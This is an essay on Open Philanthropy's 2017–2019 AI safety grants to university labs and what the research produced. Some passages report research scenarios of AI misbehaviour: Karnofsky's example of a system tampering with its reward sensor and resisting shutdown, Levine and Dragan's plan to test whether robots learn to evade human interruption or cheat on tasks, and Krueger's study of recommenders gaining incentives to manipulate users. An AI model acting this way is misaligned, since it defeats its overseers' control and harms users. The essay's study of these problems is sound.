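# Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety in university machine learning labs, 2017–2019

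## Why Open Philanthropy paid machine learning professors to work on safety

Between 2017 and 2019, the foundation Open Philanthropy gave about $11.3 million to university machine learning researchers for work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Research meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including by accident, is usually called AI safety. AI alignment is the part of it concerned with making systems reliably pursue what their operators intend. The money went to Yoshua Bengio and his co-investigators at the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (Mila), Percy Liang at Stanford, several professors at the University of California, Berkeley, and fifteen PhD students on a new fellowship. There were also a few smaller awards.

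Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, mainly advised Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, who wanted to give away a very large fortune in their lifetimes. It grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and became a separate organisation in 2017. In a December 2017 talk, its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, described its approach as hits-based giving, which meant trying many things, expecting many to fail, and hoping for a few successes large enough to make up for the failures (transcript in GiveWell 2018). His model was the Rockefeller Foundation's research on improved crops, which he credited with saving more than a billion people from starvation. He said that with successes that large, it would be fine if only one attempt in ten worked. By that standard, one disappointing grant to a professor is weak evidence that funding professors was a mistake.

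### The 2016 decision

In 2016 Karnofsky announced, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that Open Philanthropy would make these risks a major priority and devote more senior staff time to them that year than to any other cause. His case rested on what it calls transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He put the chance of its arrival within 20 years at 10% or more, though he was much more confident in "at least 1%". He expected AI to do good on balance, but worried about deliberate misuse and accidents with very capable systems.

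One source of such accidents is reward misspecification, which means giving a system an objective that differs from what its designers want, so that it scores well without doing what they intended. Karnofsky illustrated a closely related danger with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a numerical reward. DeepMind's Atari player, for example, learned to maximise the game score. A far more capable system acting in the real world might discover that it could tamper with the sensor that reports its reward, and then try to keep anyone from switching it off. Formally, this would be a correct solution to the problem its designers set. Testing might not catch this behaviour, because it becomes possible only once a system is sophisticated and has a lot of access to the real world.

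Karnofsky's biggest reservation had long been that nobody could do useful work so far ahead. He changed his mind partly because, if transformative AI did come within 20 years, research on the methods of 2016 had a better chance of still being relevant. Conversations with researchers had also turned up concrete problems that seemed worth working on regardless of when transformative AI arrived. And even if the particular projects produced nothing useful, more people with strong technical backgrounds would be thinking about the risks. This is the reasoning behind field-building, which means funding people, students and meetings to help a research field grow rather than to get a particular result.

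Only a few organisations were devoted to these risks. Most had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with given resources, and Karnofsky saw little overlap between their staff and people with substantial experience in mainstream machine learning. Academics had little career incentive to take up the subject. Open Philanthropy asked for 35 conversations with AI researchers it did not already know well and got 25, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior people in private labs. Most of the researchers had not spent significant time on the question. Fewer were strongly sceptical than Karnofsky had expected, but a few high-profile researchers whom he suspected of scepticism declined to talk, so the sample probably overrepresented sympathetic researchers. There was some latent interest in the subject, since many strong academics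 had applied the year before to a grant competition that Open Philanthropy co-funded with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with such risks.

Later in 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended its first big academic grant, $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The center would be led by Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks. The foundation knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on reducing these risks. It hoped that a well-funded center at a major university would make the subject easier for other researchers to approach and establish it within machine learning. Two of Russell's Berkeley colleagues at the center, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, later received grants of their own.

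Russell needed no persuading to work on safety, but several of the later grants went to professors who would spend most of their research time on other things. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017) gives three goals for supporting top AI researchers in this way: to build a pipeline of younger researchers, to make progress on technical problems, and to further establish AI safety as a field. Open Philanthropy repeated these goals almost unchanged when it funded Dragan and Sergey Levine at Berkeley, and gave the pipeline as its reason for wanting top researchers. A grant can meet one of these goals without meeting the others. A famous professor's interest may make the subject respectable without producing any useful results, and a good paper may not lead to any student continuing the work.

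### Dewey's argument

Daniel Dewey, the program officer who investigated most of these grants, made the fullest public case for the programme in a talk. Dewey (2017) started from the same forecast as Karnofsky, a chance above 10% of transformative AI by 2036. He named a year so that the date would not stay 20 years away forever. He thought the foundation could make the biggest difference if AI came early. A major test for any grant was therefore whether it would be useful if artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly anything a human can, arrived within about 20 years.

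Dewey then raised the problem of feedback. Nobody can run the long-term future several times to see which intervention helps, so a funder gets almost no signal about whether its work is doing any good. Dewey proposed tracking the field's growth in size and quality instead. He admitted that growth might turn out to be the wrong thing to pursue, but it could at least be measured. Growth is a rather weak measure of a grant, though, because a field can grow while its members work on the wrong problems, or for reasons that have nothing to do with the funder. A funder needs to know what happened that would not have happened without the grant, and a head count doesn't measure this counterfactual effect.

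Dewey's argument for funding machine learning departments was that they already had people with the skills alignment research needs. By contrast, he said the foundation was not sure how to build a field that studies how governments and companies should respond to advanced AI, or where to find people for it. He named two technical priorities. The first was reward learning, in which a system works out what people want by interacting with them and acts cautiously while it is unsure. The second was reliability, so that a system trained in a narrow set of situations does not behave very differently in new ones. He illustrated this with a photograph of a panda, altered so that a neural network would misclassify it. The ability to give right answers on inputs deliberately altered to fool the model is called adversarial robustness, and it was already a popular topic in machine learning.

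Dewey thought that in the worst case, the foundation would build a field and alignment would turn out to be easier than expected, which he considered fairly harmless. Karnofsky had been more worried a year earlier, warning that pushing lines of research without buy-in from leading researchers could lead people to take the whole subject less seriously. But that risk is a reason to work through established professors.

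Dewey called the next problem a puzzle of "chickens and eggs". Students who want to write a thesis on alignment need a professor willing to supervise it, and professors who want to start such work need interested students. Both need workshops to learn what others are doing and which questions matter, preferably at the big conferences, since machine learning researchers publish there more than in journals. Each of these is of little use without the others, so a funder has reason to pay for all of them at once.

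Finally, Dewey said that such a community had obvious value over several decades. He claimed that funding it was among the best ways to get experts ready even on short timelines, because PhD students already had many of the necessary skills and could start on the problems right away.

Given his 20-year test for grants, his argument depends heavily on this step. It looks sound if transformative AI arrives in 2036. Five years of support for students chosen in 2018 would end in 2023, leaving them thirteen years to do research, train others or join a company. If transformative AI had arrived six or seven years after the talk, they would have had little to offer beyond their dissertations. The claim therefore works only if "short" means roughly two decades.

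"Among the best ways" also implies a comparison, but Dewey did not spell out the alternatives. An obvious one was to work with the companies and labs building the most advanced systems. A few months earlier, in explaining a grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab, Open Philanthropy (2017) had argued that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations devoted only to reducing risk. It also thought that industry might gain in importance relative to academia as AI progressed. At the December 2017 event, someone raised a similar worry with Karnofsky, asking whether Google could simply outspend everyone on capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful whether or not it makes them safer. He conceded that much of the best work was moving to industry. He answered that an academic field would still matter because it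 could advise companies when they came to need it, and because it would show that there was serious safety work to be done, which would make it easier to press companies to hire safety teams. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the academic field an aid to the labs, and they depend on the labs choosing to listen.

When asked about arms races, Dewey said that strategy needed experts working on it full time and was not something people could do "in our spare time". That answer did not concern technical research, but earlier in the talk he had said that in a well-prepared world, people in both technical research and strategy would have spent much of their careers thinking full time about these problems. Liang, Levine and Dragan each planned to give about 20% of their time, so if anyone was going to meet that standard, it was their students. The programme's success on short timelines therefore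 depends heavily on what those students chose to do next.

Another questioner asked whether AI could be slowed down until the field matured. Dewey saw no good way to do that, which strengthens the case for preparing people early. He added that much safety research requires a certain level of AI capability, and he doubted that safety and capabilities were two separate technologies in a race. This helps explain why he wanted the work done inside strong machine learning groups. It also means that some safety questions could not be studied properly until better systems existed, and that a funder would often struggle to tell whether a project in such a group was safety research or ordinary machine learning with a new motivation.

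### How the foundation made the grants

Dewey said the method was personal and hands-on because the foundation's interests were unusual and hard to communicate. For some professors, it began with a planning grant. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, lists a $25,000 grant to Liang in March 2017, which paid for the time he spent on Open Philanthropy's investigation of a much larger grant.

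Liang then wrote a description of the problems he wanted to work on, why they mattered and how he might make progress. Two technical advisers, outside AI researchers whom Open Philanthropy asked to judge research proposals, reviewed it. Both recommended the grant, though they disagreed with Liang, and with each other, about parts of the description. The foundation left the agenda open and expected to debate these points over the years. Liang had already once persuaded Dewey of the value of a line of research that Dewey doubted. Open Philanthropy gave Bengio similar freedom at Mila, but said it would probably not renew the grant if he spent half or more of the money on directions it did not find promising (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

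Open Philanthropy chose to rely heavily on advisers because Karnofsky did not want nontechnical staff picking research projects. But the circle of advisers was small. In its account of the OpenAI grant, the foundation named two of them, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, and disclosed that they shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Karnofsky had listed the risk of an "echo chamber" among his reservations in 2016. The published accounts do not identify the two people who reviewed Liang's proposal.

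After the grant began, the foundation planned to have a thorough conversation with Liang roughly every six months, with informal ones in between. Renewal would depend on the advisers' view of his research, his next steps, and how well his group had served as a pipeline for students. The third goal, establishing the field, was not one of the criteria, perhaps because it could not be judged from a single professor's record.

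Open Philanthropy also held a workshop for grantees and possible grantees, mainly to see what would happen if it asked academics to give talks on alignment. Dewey was pleased with how quickly they took to the subject. Open Philanthropy supported conference workshops with small grants as well, recommending $6,771 for one on machine learning and computer security at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

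### What it spent

Open Philanthropy made the grants to Mila, Liang, and Levine and Dragan in 2017, the last of them in October (Open Philanthropy, *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research*, 2017). Two more Berkeley grants followed, one to Abbeel and Aviv Tamar for work on robustness and interpretability (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)*, 2018) and one to Jacob Steinhardt for work on robustness, value learning and other topics (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*, 2019). Open Philanthropy described a gift to Dan Boneh and his PhD student Florian Tramèr at Stanford, for research on machine learning security, as "a small nudge" to the field. The remaining grants went directly to students.

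| Recipient | Date | Amount | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percy Liang, Stanford (planning grant) | March 2017 | $25,000 | not stated |
| Percy Liang, Stanford | May 2017 | $1,337,600 | 4 years |
| Yoshua Bengio and co-investigators, Mila | July 2017 | $2,400,000 | 4 years |
| Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, Berkeley | October 2017 | $1,450,016 | 4 years |
| PhD fellowship, class of 2018 (7 fellows) | May 2018 | $1,245,000 | 5 years |
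| Two scholarships | 2018 | $159,000 | 2 years |
| Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar, Berkeley | November 2018 | $1,145,000 | 3 years |
| PhD fellowship, class of 2019 (8 fellows) | May 2019 | $2,325,000 | 5 years |
| Jacob Steinhardt, Berkeley | December 2019 | $1,111,000 | 3 years |
| Dan Boneh and Florian Tramèr, Stanford | not stated | $100,000 | not stated |
| **Total** | | **$11,297,616** | |

The student award amounts are estimates, because nobody knew future tuition costs and exchange rates. For the first fellowship class, Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018) lists $1,245,000, while Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018) lists an earlier figure of $1,135,000. Open Philanthropy gives the same caution about the second class, in *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* (2019), and about the two scholarships.

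About $7.6 million of the total went to professors and $3.7 million directly to students. The professors' grants also paid for students, about three in Liang's group and four with Levine and Dragan, so the students' share was larger than this split shows.

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years from March 2017, more than two and a half times the total of all the grants in the table. It expected the main benefit to come from the partnership, which gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board and joint oversight of its safety and governance work. In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, Karnofsky (2018) put the foundation's 2017 grants on AI risk at about $40 million. The OpenAI grant made up three-quarters of that, and the table's 2017 university grants made up about an eighth.

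## Mila: backing Yoshua Bengio's group

Yoshua Bengio was the most prominent researcher the programme funded. He helped pioneer deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks, and later shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called computing's Nobel prize. He had spent his career trying to make neural networks more capable. His support for AI safety could help establish it as a field.

### The terms of the 2017 grant

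Open Philanthropy set out its reasoning in *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017). Bengio and his co-investigators at the Université de Montréal would get $400,000 a year for four years. Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup, two McGill University professors associated with the lab, would share $200,000 a year. These were the amounts the professors said they could use productively. Open Philanthropy thought Mila was already fairly well funded and could not do much with extra money.

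A well-funded lab can usually pay for the projects it cares about, so it is doubtful that the grant led to research Mila wouldn't have done anyway. The best counterargument is that the foundation was paying for the group's attention to safety. Few other funders were asking Bengio how much safety research his group could do.

Open Philanthropy's published case rested largely on the young researchers in Bengio's lab. Many of the most talented people in machine learning spent time there before moving to other universities or to industry, so ideas that took hold in the lab could spread. Open Philanthropy also expected Bengio to encourage his lab to join the safety community, and reported "significant overlap between his perspective on AI safety and ours".

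Some of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had reservations about Bengio's research plan. The foundation was not very worried, because it expected researchers in a new field to disagree and thought the grant would be worthwhile even if Bengio did exactly what he had proposed. It planned to talk with him after six months and then once a year, and to decide in 2020 whether to renew the grant.

Renewal was likely if the advisers and others in the field thought the research was going well, and if the foundation and Bengio better understood each other's views on why it was valuable. The foundation would accept up to half of the money going to work it did not find promising. That limit was fairly lenient, and outsiders cannot apply it without knowing what the advisers thought of each project. These criteria also left out the pipeline, which had been a main reason for choosing Bengio.

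### Research at McGill

Open Philanthropy's account of the grant lists no results, so the best public evidence of what it paid for is in papers' acknowledgements. *Safe Option-Critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2018) acknowledges funding from Open Philanthropy. All three authors were at McGill, so the money presumably came from Pineau and Precup's share.

Their paper is about reinforcement learning agents that learn "options", which are reusable routines with their own rules for acting and stopping. Such an agent keeps a running prediction of future reward and corrects it after each step. The size of the correction is the temporal-difference error, δ. When δ varies a lot, the value of a routine is uncertain. Jain and colleagues therefore trained the agent to maximise expected reward minus a penalty for large errors:

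$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Q(s_0,\omega_0) - \psi\,\mathbb{E}\left[\delta^2(s_0,\omega_0,a)\right]\,\right]$$

Here Q is the expected total reward from starting in state s₀ with routine ω₀, a is the action taken, and ψ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting ψ to zero removes the penalty and gives an ordinary agent.

In one experiment, the agent had to cross four connected rooms to reach a goal worth 50 points. Ordinary squares gave no reward. A patch of slippery "frozen" squares gave a random reward between −15 and 15, averaging zero. The ordinary agent took the shortest route, across the frozen patch. With ψ set to 0.05, the agent learned to go around the patch, and its total reward varied less from one attempt to the next.

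The researchers also tested the method on three Atari games, with these average scores over 100 games:

| Penalty ψ | Ms. Pac-Man | Amidar | Q\*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary agent) | 2,285 | 761 | 16,881 |
| 0.05 | 2,481 | 569 | 17,642 |
| 0.10 | 2,711 | 925 | 14,490 |
| 0.15 | 2,056 | 781 | 1,478 |
| 0.25 | 2,290 | 459 | 298 |

For each game, some setting of the penalty beat the ordinary agent, but no single setting did so in all three. A strong penalty ruined the agent's play at Q\*bert.

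The paper defines safety as preventing undesirable behaviour, particularly by keeping an agent out of undesirable states while it learns. This is a real problem, but quite different from the concern that led to the grant. The method penalises unpredictable reward rather than harm, so the penalty does not cover damage that the reward leaves out. An agent that had seized control of its own reward sensor, as in Karnofsky's 2016 example, could give itself perfectly steady rewards and incur no penalty.

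Precup was also working on this subject long before the grant. She had co-written a paper on risk-directed exploration in 2005, and the paper's measure of predictability comes from work she published with Clement Gehring in 2013. The grant may have paid for more of this research, but it did not draw her to a new topic. Jain later developed the idea in *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2021), and *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) builds on that version.

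Another paper Precup co-wrote, *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018), is closer to alignment because it deals with reward misspecification. The agent watches an expert and works out which reward functions would explain the expert's behaviour. It then picks the policy that does best under the worst of them. In one test, the expert had shown how to cross four kinds of terrain, and the agent then faced a larger map with a fifth. With no evidence that the new terrain was safe, the agent avoided it entirely. It is not known whether Open Philanthropy's money paid for any of this. Safe reinforcement learning at McGill also had other funders. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020), from Pineau's group, credits Canada's national science and engineering research council.

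### David Krueger

Bengio's share was two-thirds of the grant, and its results are harder to trace. The clearest example of alignment research at Mila in these years came from a student, David Krueger, who was already worried about human extinction from AI when he arrived. Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he went to study under Bengio hoping the experts had good reasons not to be concerned, but found that "nobody was really thinking about it". He said the topic was taboo for most of his time in the field, and researchers feared for their careers if they raised it.

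Bengio supervised Krueger's master's degree, and Aaron Courville, another Mila professor, supervised his PhD. In an autumn 2023 interview with the journalist Garrison Lovely, *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, Bengio recalled that Krueger had been very concerned about these questions, but said that he himself "didn't really pay too much attention to this".

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied how a system can improve its score by changing the people it serves. For example, a news recommender trained to predict clicks can raise its score by modelling its users better or by making them more predictable. The paper shows that a system trained only on immediate results can still have an incentive to change its users, contrary to what designers often assume.

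In one test, an agent repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always gave a higher reward in the current round but lowered the reward in the next. The researchers set the agent to maximise only its immediate reward, so it was supposed to defect, and under a standard training method it did. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Agents trained this way often cooperated, giving up immediate reward for more reward later, although the researchers had not changed the reward function. Moving the learners between copies of the environment mostly fixed the problem in this test but did not work in a simulated news recommender.

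This work is much more directly relevant to alignment than the penalty for unpredictable reward, because it shows how a change in training can create an incentive to manipulate users. But Krueger began it while at DeepMind, and the acknowledgements list safety researchers there and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, but not Open Philanthropy. Given how long he had been worried, he would probably have done this kind of research anyway. The grant might still have given him more colleagues to do it with, but there is no public record of which students it supported.

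### What came after the grant

The planned renewal does not seem to have happened. Open Philanthropy's list of grants under the lab's old name has no entries between July 2017 and November 2021, and Vipul Naik's database of publicly announced donations has no renewal either. The foundation did renew Percy Liang's grant at Stanford. It has published no reason for the gap at Mila. Bengio may have failed the test, or he may not have needed the money, and nothing in the public record makes either explanation more likely.

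Open Philanthropy's *Mila — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* describes a November 2021 grant of $237,931 for research on AI consciousness and moral patienthood, meaning whether AI systems could matter morally for their own sake. A companion grant of $210,552 went to the Université de Montréal for the same project, according to Longterm Wiki's *Université de Montréal — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. Naik takes the Mila award as a sign of continued satisfaction with the lab, but notes that it was much smaller and narrower than the first. The award is weak evidence of satisfaction, because a funder can like a consciousness project without being pleased with earlier safety research.

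In 2023 Open Philanthropy paid $50,000 for a workshop on human-level AI that Jacob Steinhardt led at Mila. It resumed general support for safety research in May 2024, recommending $2 million over two years, or $1 million a year compared with $600,000 a year under the original grant. By then Bengio had become one of the best-known people warning about AI, so his change of mind may well have led to the grant.

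### How Bengio changed his mind

In January 2017, six months before the first grant, Bengio attended a conference on beneficial AI organised by the Future of Life Institute. He told Conn (2017), in *Yoshua Bengio Interview*, that the discussions of safe AI had left "a strong impression" on him and that he found Stuart Russell's technical proposals inspiring. He agreed that he had thought less about safety before the conference. He added that the conference had been useful "in the context of doing this grant" and for getting to know a community he had not really known. He did not name the grant, but if he meant Open Philanthropy's, applying for it was bringing him into contact with safety researchers before any money arrived.

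Bengio's later account makes this change look fairly shallow. In 2019, two years into a grant that was paying his group to study AI safety, he read a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible*. He writes in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he understood the argument intellectually but had not absorbed what it meant for his own career. He still thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. He was glad that some people studied AI safety, but was "quite content to continue" his own work on building deliberate reasoning into neural networks.

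He also told Lovely that perhaps as recently as five years earlier, in 2018, he might have said that people would simply build smarter-than-human machines to do what they wanted. That is hard to reconcile with the "significant overlap" the foundation reported in 2017, unless the overlap was mostly about which technical problems were interesting.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed Bengio's view. Over the winter and spring of 2023, he revised his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He signed an open letter calling for caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. He also "started reading more about AI safety" and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. That May, he and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with him, were the lead signatories of a statement, initiated by Krueger, that called reducing the risk of extinction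 from AI a global priority.

Bengio then reorganised his research around the problem. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that began at Mila, with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million (Waters 2025, *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*). It is developing "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and answer questions truthfully without pursuing goals of its own, and could be used to oversee AI agents. LawZero listed Open Philanthropy among its early donors, along with the Future of Life Institute, Skype founding engineer Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. In September 2026 LawZero announced a commitment of up to CAD $300 million from Canada and Germany (LawZero 2026). It now calls the way companies build frontier AI "dangerously flawed" and says they cannot reliably control the systems they are training.

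### Whether the grant helped change it

Bengio described his reasoning to Lovely as "one plus one equals two". Reading Russell's book had begun to persuade him that safety was a hard problem, and he concluded from GPT that there might be little time to solve it. The grant cannot have contributed much to the second belief. It could have contributed to the first by putting him in touch with people who took the problem seriously, but he credits Russell. Open Philanthropy may have influenced him more by supporting Russell's center at Berkeley than through the grant to Mila, although Russell was making these arguments before the center existed.

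Bengio's 2023 essay does not mention the grant, but people are not always good judges of what influenced them, so the omission does not show that the grant had no effect. Hinton, who was not among the programme's recipients, began warning of extinction at about the same time. This suggests that the new models were enough to change a leading researcher's mind without a grant.

The grant's effect on Bengio's views was therefore probably small. The grant may have made his response in 2023 quicker or better informed, since he already knew people in the field. He thanks Krueger in his essay, for example, though Krueger had come to Mila well before 2017.

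The foundation's notes from its yearly conversations with Bengio would be the best evidence. If they show that he took loss of control more seriously between 2017 and 2021, the case for the grant would be much stronger. A list of the students the grant paid for would also help, particularly if any of them later argued with him about ChatGPT. It would also help to know whether Bengio thinks he would have gone to the 2017 conference, or read Russell's draft, if nobody had offered him money to work on safety.

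## Stanford and Berkeley: what the research grants produced

The Stanford and Berkeley grants left a clearer research record than the grant to Bengio's group. Several papers acknowledge Open Philanthropy's funding, and the foundation published the main recipients' plans for the money, so readers can compare those plans with the results.

### Percy Liang's four topics

Liang planned to choose among four topics. Two were adversarial robustness and verification (checking that a machine learning system's software does what its designers intended). The others were calibrated uncertainty, so that a system could flag when it was likely to be wrong, and letting people set a system's goals by talking to it in English or a specially designed language.

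According to Open Philanthropy, Liang thought experiments could show whether he was making progress on these topics. He also thought the general principles were reasonably likely to be relevant to catastrophic risks, though this would be much harder to evaluate. The foundation attributed its disagreements with him largely to differing intuitions and could easily imagine coming to agree with him. It was "highly confident" that he shared its values, and thought that if it didn't renew the grant, the most likely reason would be that Liang had decided alignment research didn't suit him or his students.

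Open Philanthropy renewed the grant in November 2021, recommending another $1.5 million over three years, or $500,000 a year compared with about $334,000 under the first grant. The stated aims were technical progress and a pipeline of young researchers. They no longer included establishing the field, the third goal in 2017. The advisers were presumably satisfied, but the foundation did not publish their assessment.

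### A guarantee against attacks

The best-documented result is a method for proving that an image classifier will withstand attack, presented by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018). They wanted to end a cycle in which researchers published a defence and tested it against known attacks, and then someone broke it with a new one. The paper's conference version credits awards from Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute.

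Suppose an attacker may change each pixel of an image by at most ε. Let f(x) be the network's score for a wrong label minus its score for the right one, so that the network answers correctly when f is negative. In the simplest classifier, each pixel i has a fixed weight wᵢ in this difference, and the worst the attacker can do is easy to calculate:

$$f(\tilde{x}) \le f(x) + \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

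Here x̃ is the altered image. If the right-hand side is below zero, no permitted change can produce that wrong label.

A neural network is harder because a pixel's influence depends on the rest of the image. Raghunathan and colleagues replaced the fixed weights with the steepest slope of f anywhere within the attacker's reach. Finding that slope exactly is intractable, even for a network with one hidden layer (a single layer of intermediate units between image and answer). They therefore allowed the hidden units to switch on in any combination, including ones that no real image would produce. The resulting problem was still too hard, so they relaxed it again into a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve. Each step can only overstate the attacker's strength, so the final bound holds, but it may be far too pessimistic.

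They then trained a network to keep this bound low while classifying images correctly. The network had 500 hidden units and classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small images. It misclassified 4.2% of unaltered test images. With ε set to 0.1, a tenth of the range from black to white, the certificate guaranteed that no attack could push the error above 35%. A strong existing attack raised the error to 16%, so the true worst case was between those two figures.

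The guarantee was nearly useless for networks trained in other ways. For one such network it allowed an error of up to 93%, although the strong attack managed only 22%. The same three researchers largely fixed this in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018), which also credits Open Philanthropy. Their new method works directly with the rule each hidden unit follows. The unit outputs its input x if that is positive, and zero otherwise. An output z obeys this rule exactly when

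$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge x, \qquad z^2 = zx$$

The method relaxes the products in the last condition, which again produces a semidefinite program. It can account for how several units vary together, whereas linear programming, a rival approach, treats each unit separately. In a random network with n inputs and n hidden units, the linear programming bound grows at least as fast as n², while the semidefinite bound grows no faster than n^1.5.

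The researchers tested each method on the same 1,000 images, again with ε at 0.1:

| Network | Error under a strong attack | First certificate | Linear certificate | New certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, trained for the first certificate | 15% | 35% | 97% | 20% |
| One hidden layer, trained for the linear certificate | 18% | 93% | 22% | 20% |
| Four layers, trained against attacks | 9% | not applicable | 100% | 18% |

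The new certificate was a real advance, but it was slow, taking about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, compared with five for the linear one. Standard software could not handle convolutional networks, the usual design for images, because the optimisation problem became too large. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, later proved that for a slightly simplified attack problem the new certificate is exact with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions, and explained why it is usually too pessimistic with several hidden layers.

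The field probably didn't need the grant to get this far. J. Zico Kolter and Eric Wong independently developed the linear approach at almost the same time, and their version already worked on deeper networks. Their paper came out in 2017, shortly after the first version of the Stanford paper, so Liang's group had a draft within six months of the grant's start in July 2017. The work was probably well under way before most of the money arrived, and the grant may have contributed more to the follow-up work.

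There is little sign that anyone uses these certificates on today's large models. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists the foundation's best results from ten years of funding, but no robustness certificates for neural networks. The closest item is its support for Theorem, a company that develops ways to verify code written by AI systems. The list is an appeal to donors and leaves a lot out, but it would probably have included a technique that leading labs relied on.

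Certification takes a lot of computation, and it also requires an exact definition of failure. That is easy for a digit classifier, because the label is either right or wrong and the attacker may change each pixel only up to a set limit. Raghunathan and colleagues noted that even for images, many successful attacks make visible changes that nobody had defined mathematically. Nobody knows how to write "does not manipulate its users" as an inequality. Designers who want this kind of verification therefore have to specify precisely what they want, which is the same problem that reward misspecification poses for training.

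### Liang's later work

Liang's most useful work for current safety testing came from a later project. Coefficient Giving says it supported him in creating Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks for AI systems, and calls it "a key fixture" in the testing of frontier models before release. Open Philanthropy lists a grant of $2,937,000 to Stanford for a benchmark of this kind, more than twice what it gave Liang in 2017. Cybench measures what models can do, which was not among his four original topics. The 2017 grant may have helped by keeping him in touch with the funder and the safety community, but that link is much weaker than an acknowledgement in a paper.

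Most of Liang's visible work is now about building models. His speaker biography for *Marin* (2026), an invited talk at a leading machine learning conference, describes him as a Stanford professor who helped found two companies, Together AI and Simile AI. He also created Marin, where researchers build large models entirely in public view. At Stanford he directs the Center for Research on Foundation Models. The first two research questions on his own page, *Percy Liang*, are what such models make possible and how to build them from first principles. The foundation had worried that he might drift away from alignment. He didn't leave it altogether, but it does not look like the centre of his research.

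### Robots with the wrong objective

Sergey Levine builds robots that learn from experience, and Anca Dragan studies how robots can work with people. Their proposal was closer than Liang's to the foundation's original worry about reward misspecification. They argued in *An Empirical Exploration of AI Safety* that the number of ways to abuse a simple reward plausibly grows exponentially with the complexity of a robot's surroundings. A toy simulation would therefore miss most of these abuses, so they wanted to look for them in real robots that kept learning over long periods.

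One idea was to give robots tasks that would be easier to complete by cheating. For example, a robot told to deliver a container of liquid might empty it first to make the job easier. The researchers also planned to interrupt robots mid-task, by stopping them or guiding them by hand, to see whether they would learn to get around human oversight, how long this would take, what it would look like, and whether it would work on different people. Finally, they would test remedies, such as having the robot estimate its own uncertainty or infer a person's goals from behaviour.

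Levine and Dragan's most memorable example was a robot from one of Levine's earlier experiments that practised picking things up. It came to choose rubber erasers overwhelmingly, because it had found a good way to grasp them early on. They presented this as bias in the training data rather than a bad reward, since a robot that chooses what to practise on will mostly collect more data on the objects it already picks. But a reward for any successful grasp is also the same for a cup as for an eraser, so the two problems are hard to separate in practice.

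*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), a paper from Dragan's group that acknowledges Open Philanthropy's support, covers a small part of this plan. It studies a robot arm that learns from being pushed. The arm scores each path by a weighted sum of features, such as its height above the table, and adjusts the weights when a person pushes it. If the robot has no feature for distance from people, and someone pushes the arm away from her body in a way that also lowers it, the robot wrongly infers that she wants it closer to the table.

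Bobu and colleagues' solution was to check whether the push made sense as a way of asking for the change the robot thought it saw. They compared the actual push, u, with the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, u*:

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\left(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\right)}$$

Here k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push. A large β̂ means the person wasted little effort and probably wanted that change. A small β̂ suggests she was trying to correct something missing from the robot's model, so the robot learns little or nothing from the push.

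Twelve people pushed a physical robot arm to correct its path as it carried a cup. The researchers recorded the pushes and calculated what the robot would have inferred if it had known about only some of the features. β̂, the estimate of how well the known features explained a push, was significantly higher when the person was correcting a feature the robot knew (p = 0.0017). Pushes about unknown features still noticeably shifted the inferences about known ones, so a robot that trusted every push would have learned things nobody meant to teach it. In a second study, where the robot learned during the pushes, the method reduced this unintended learning.

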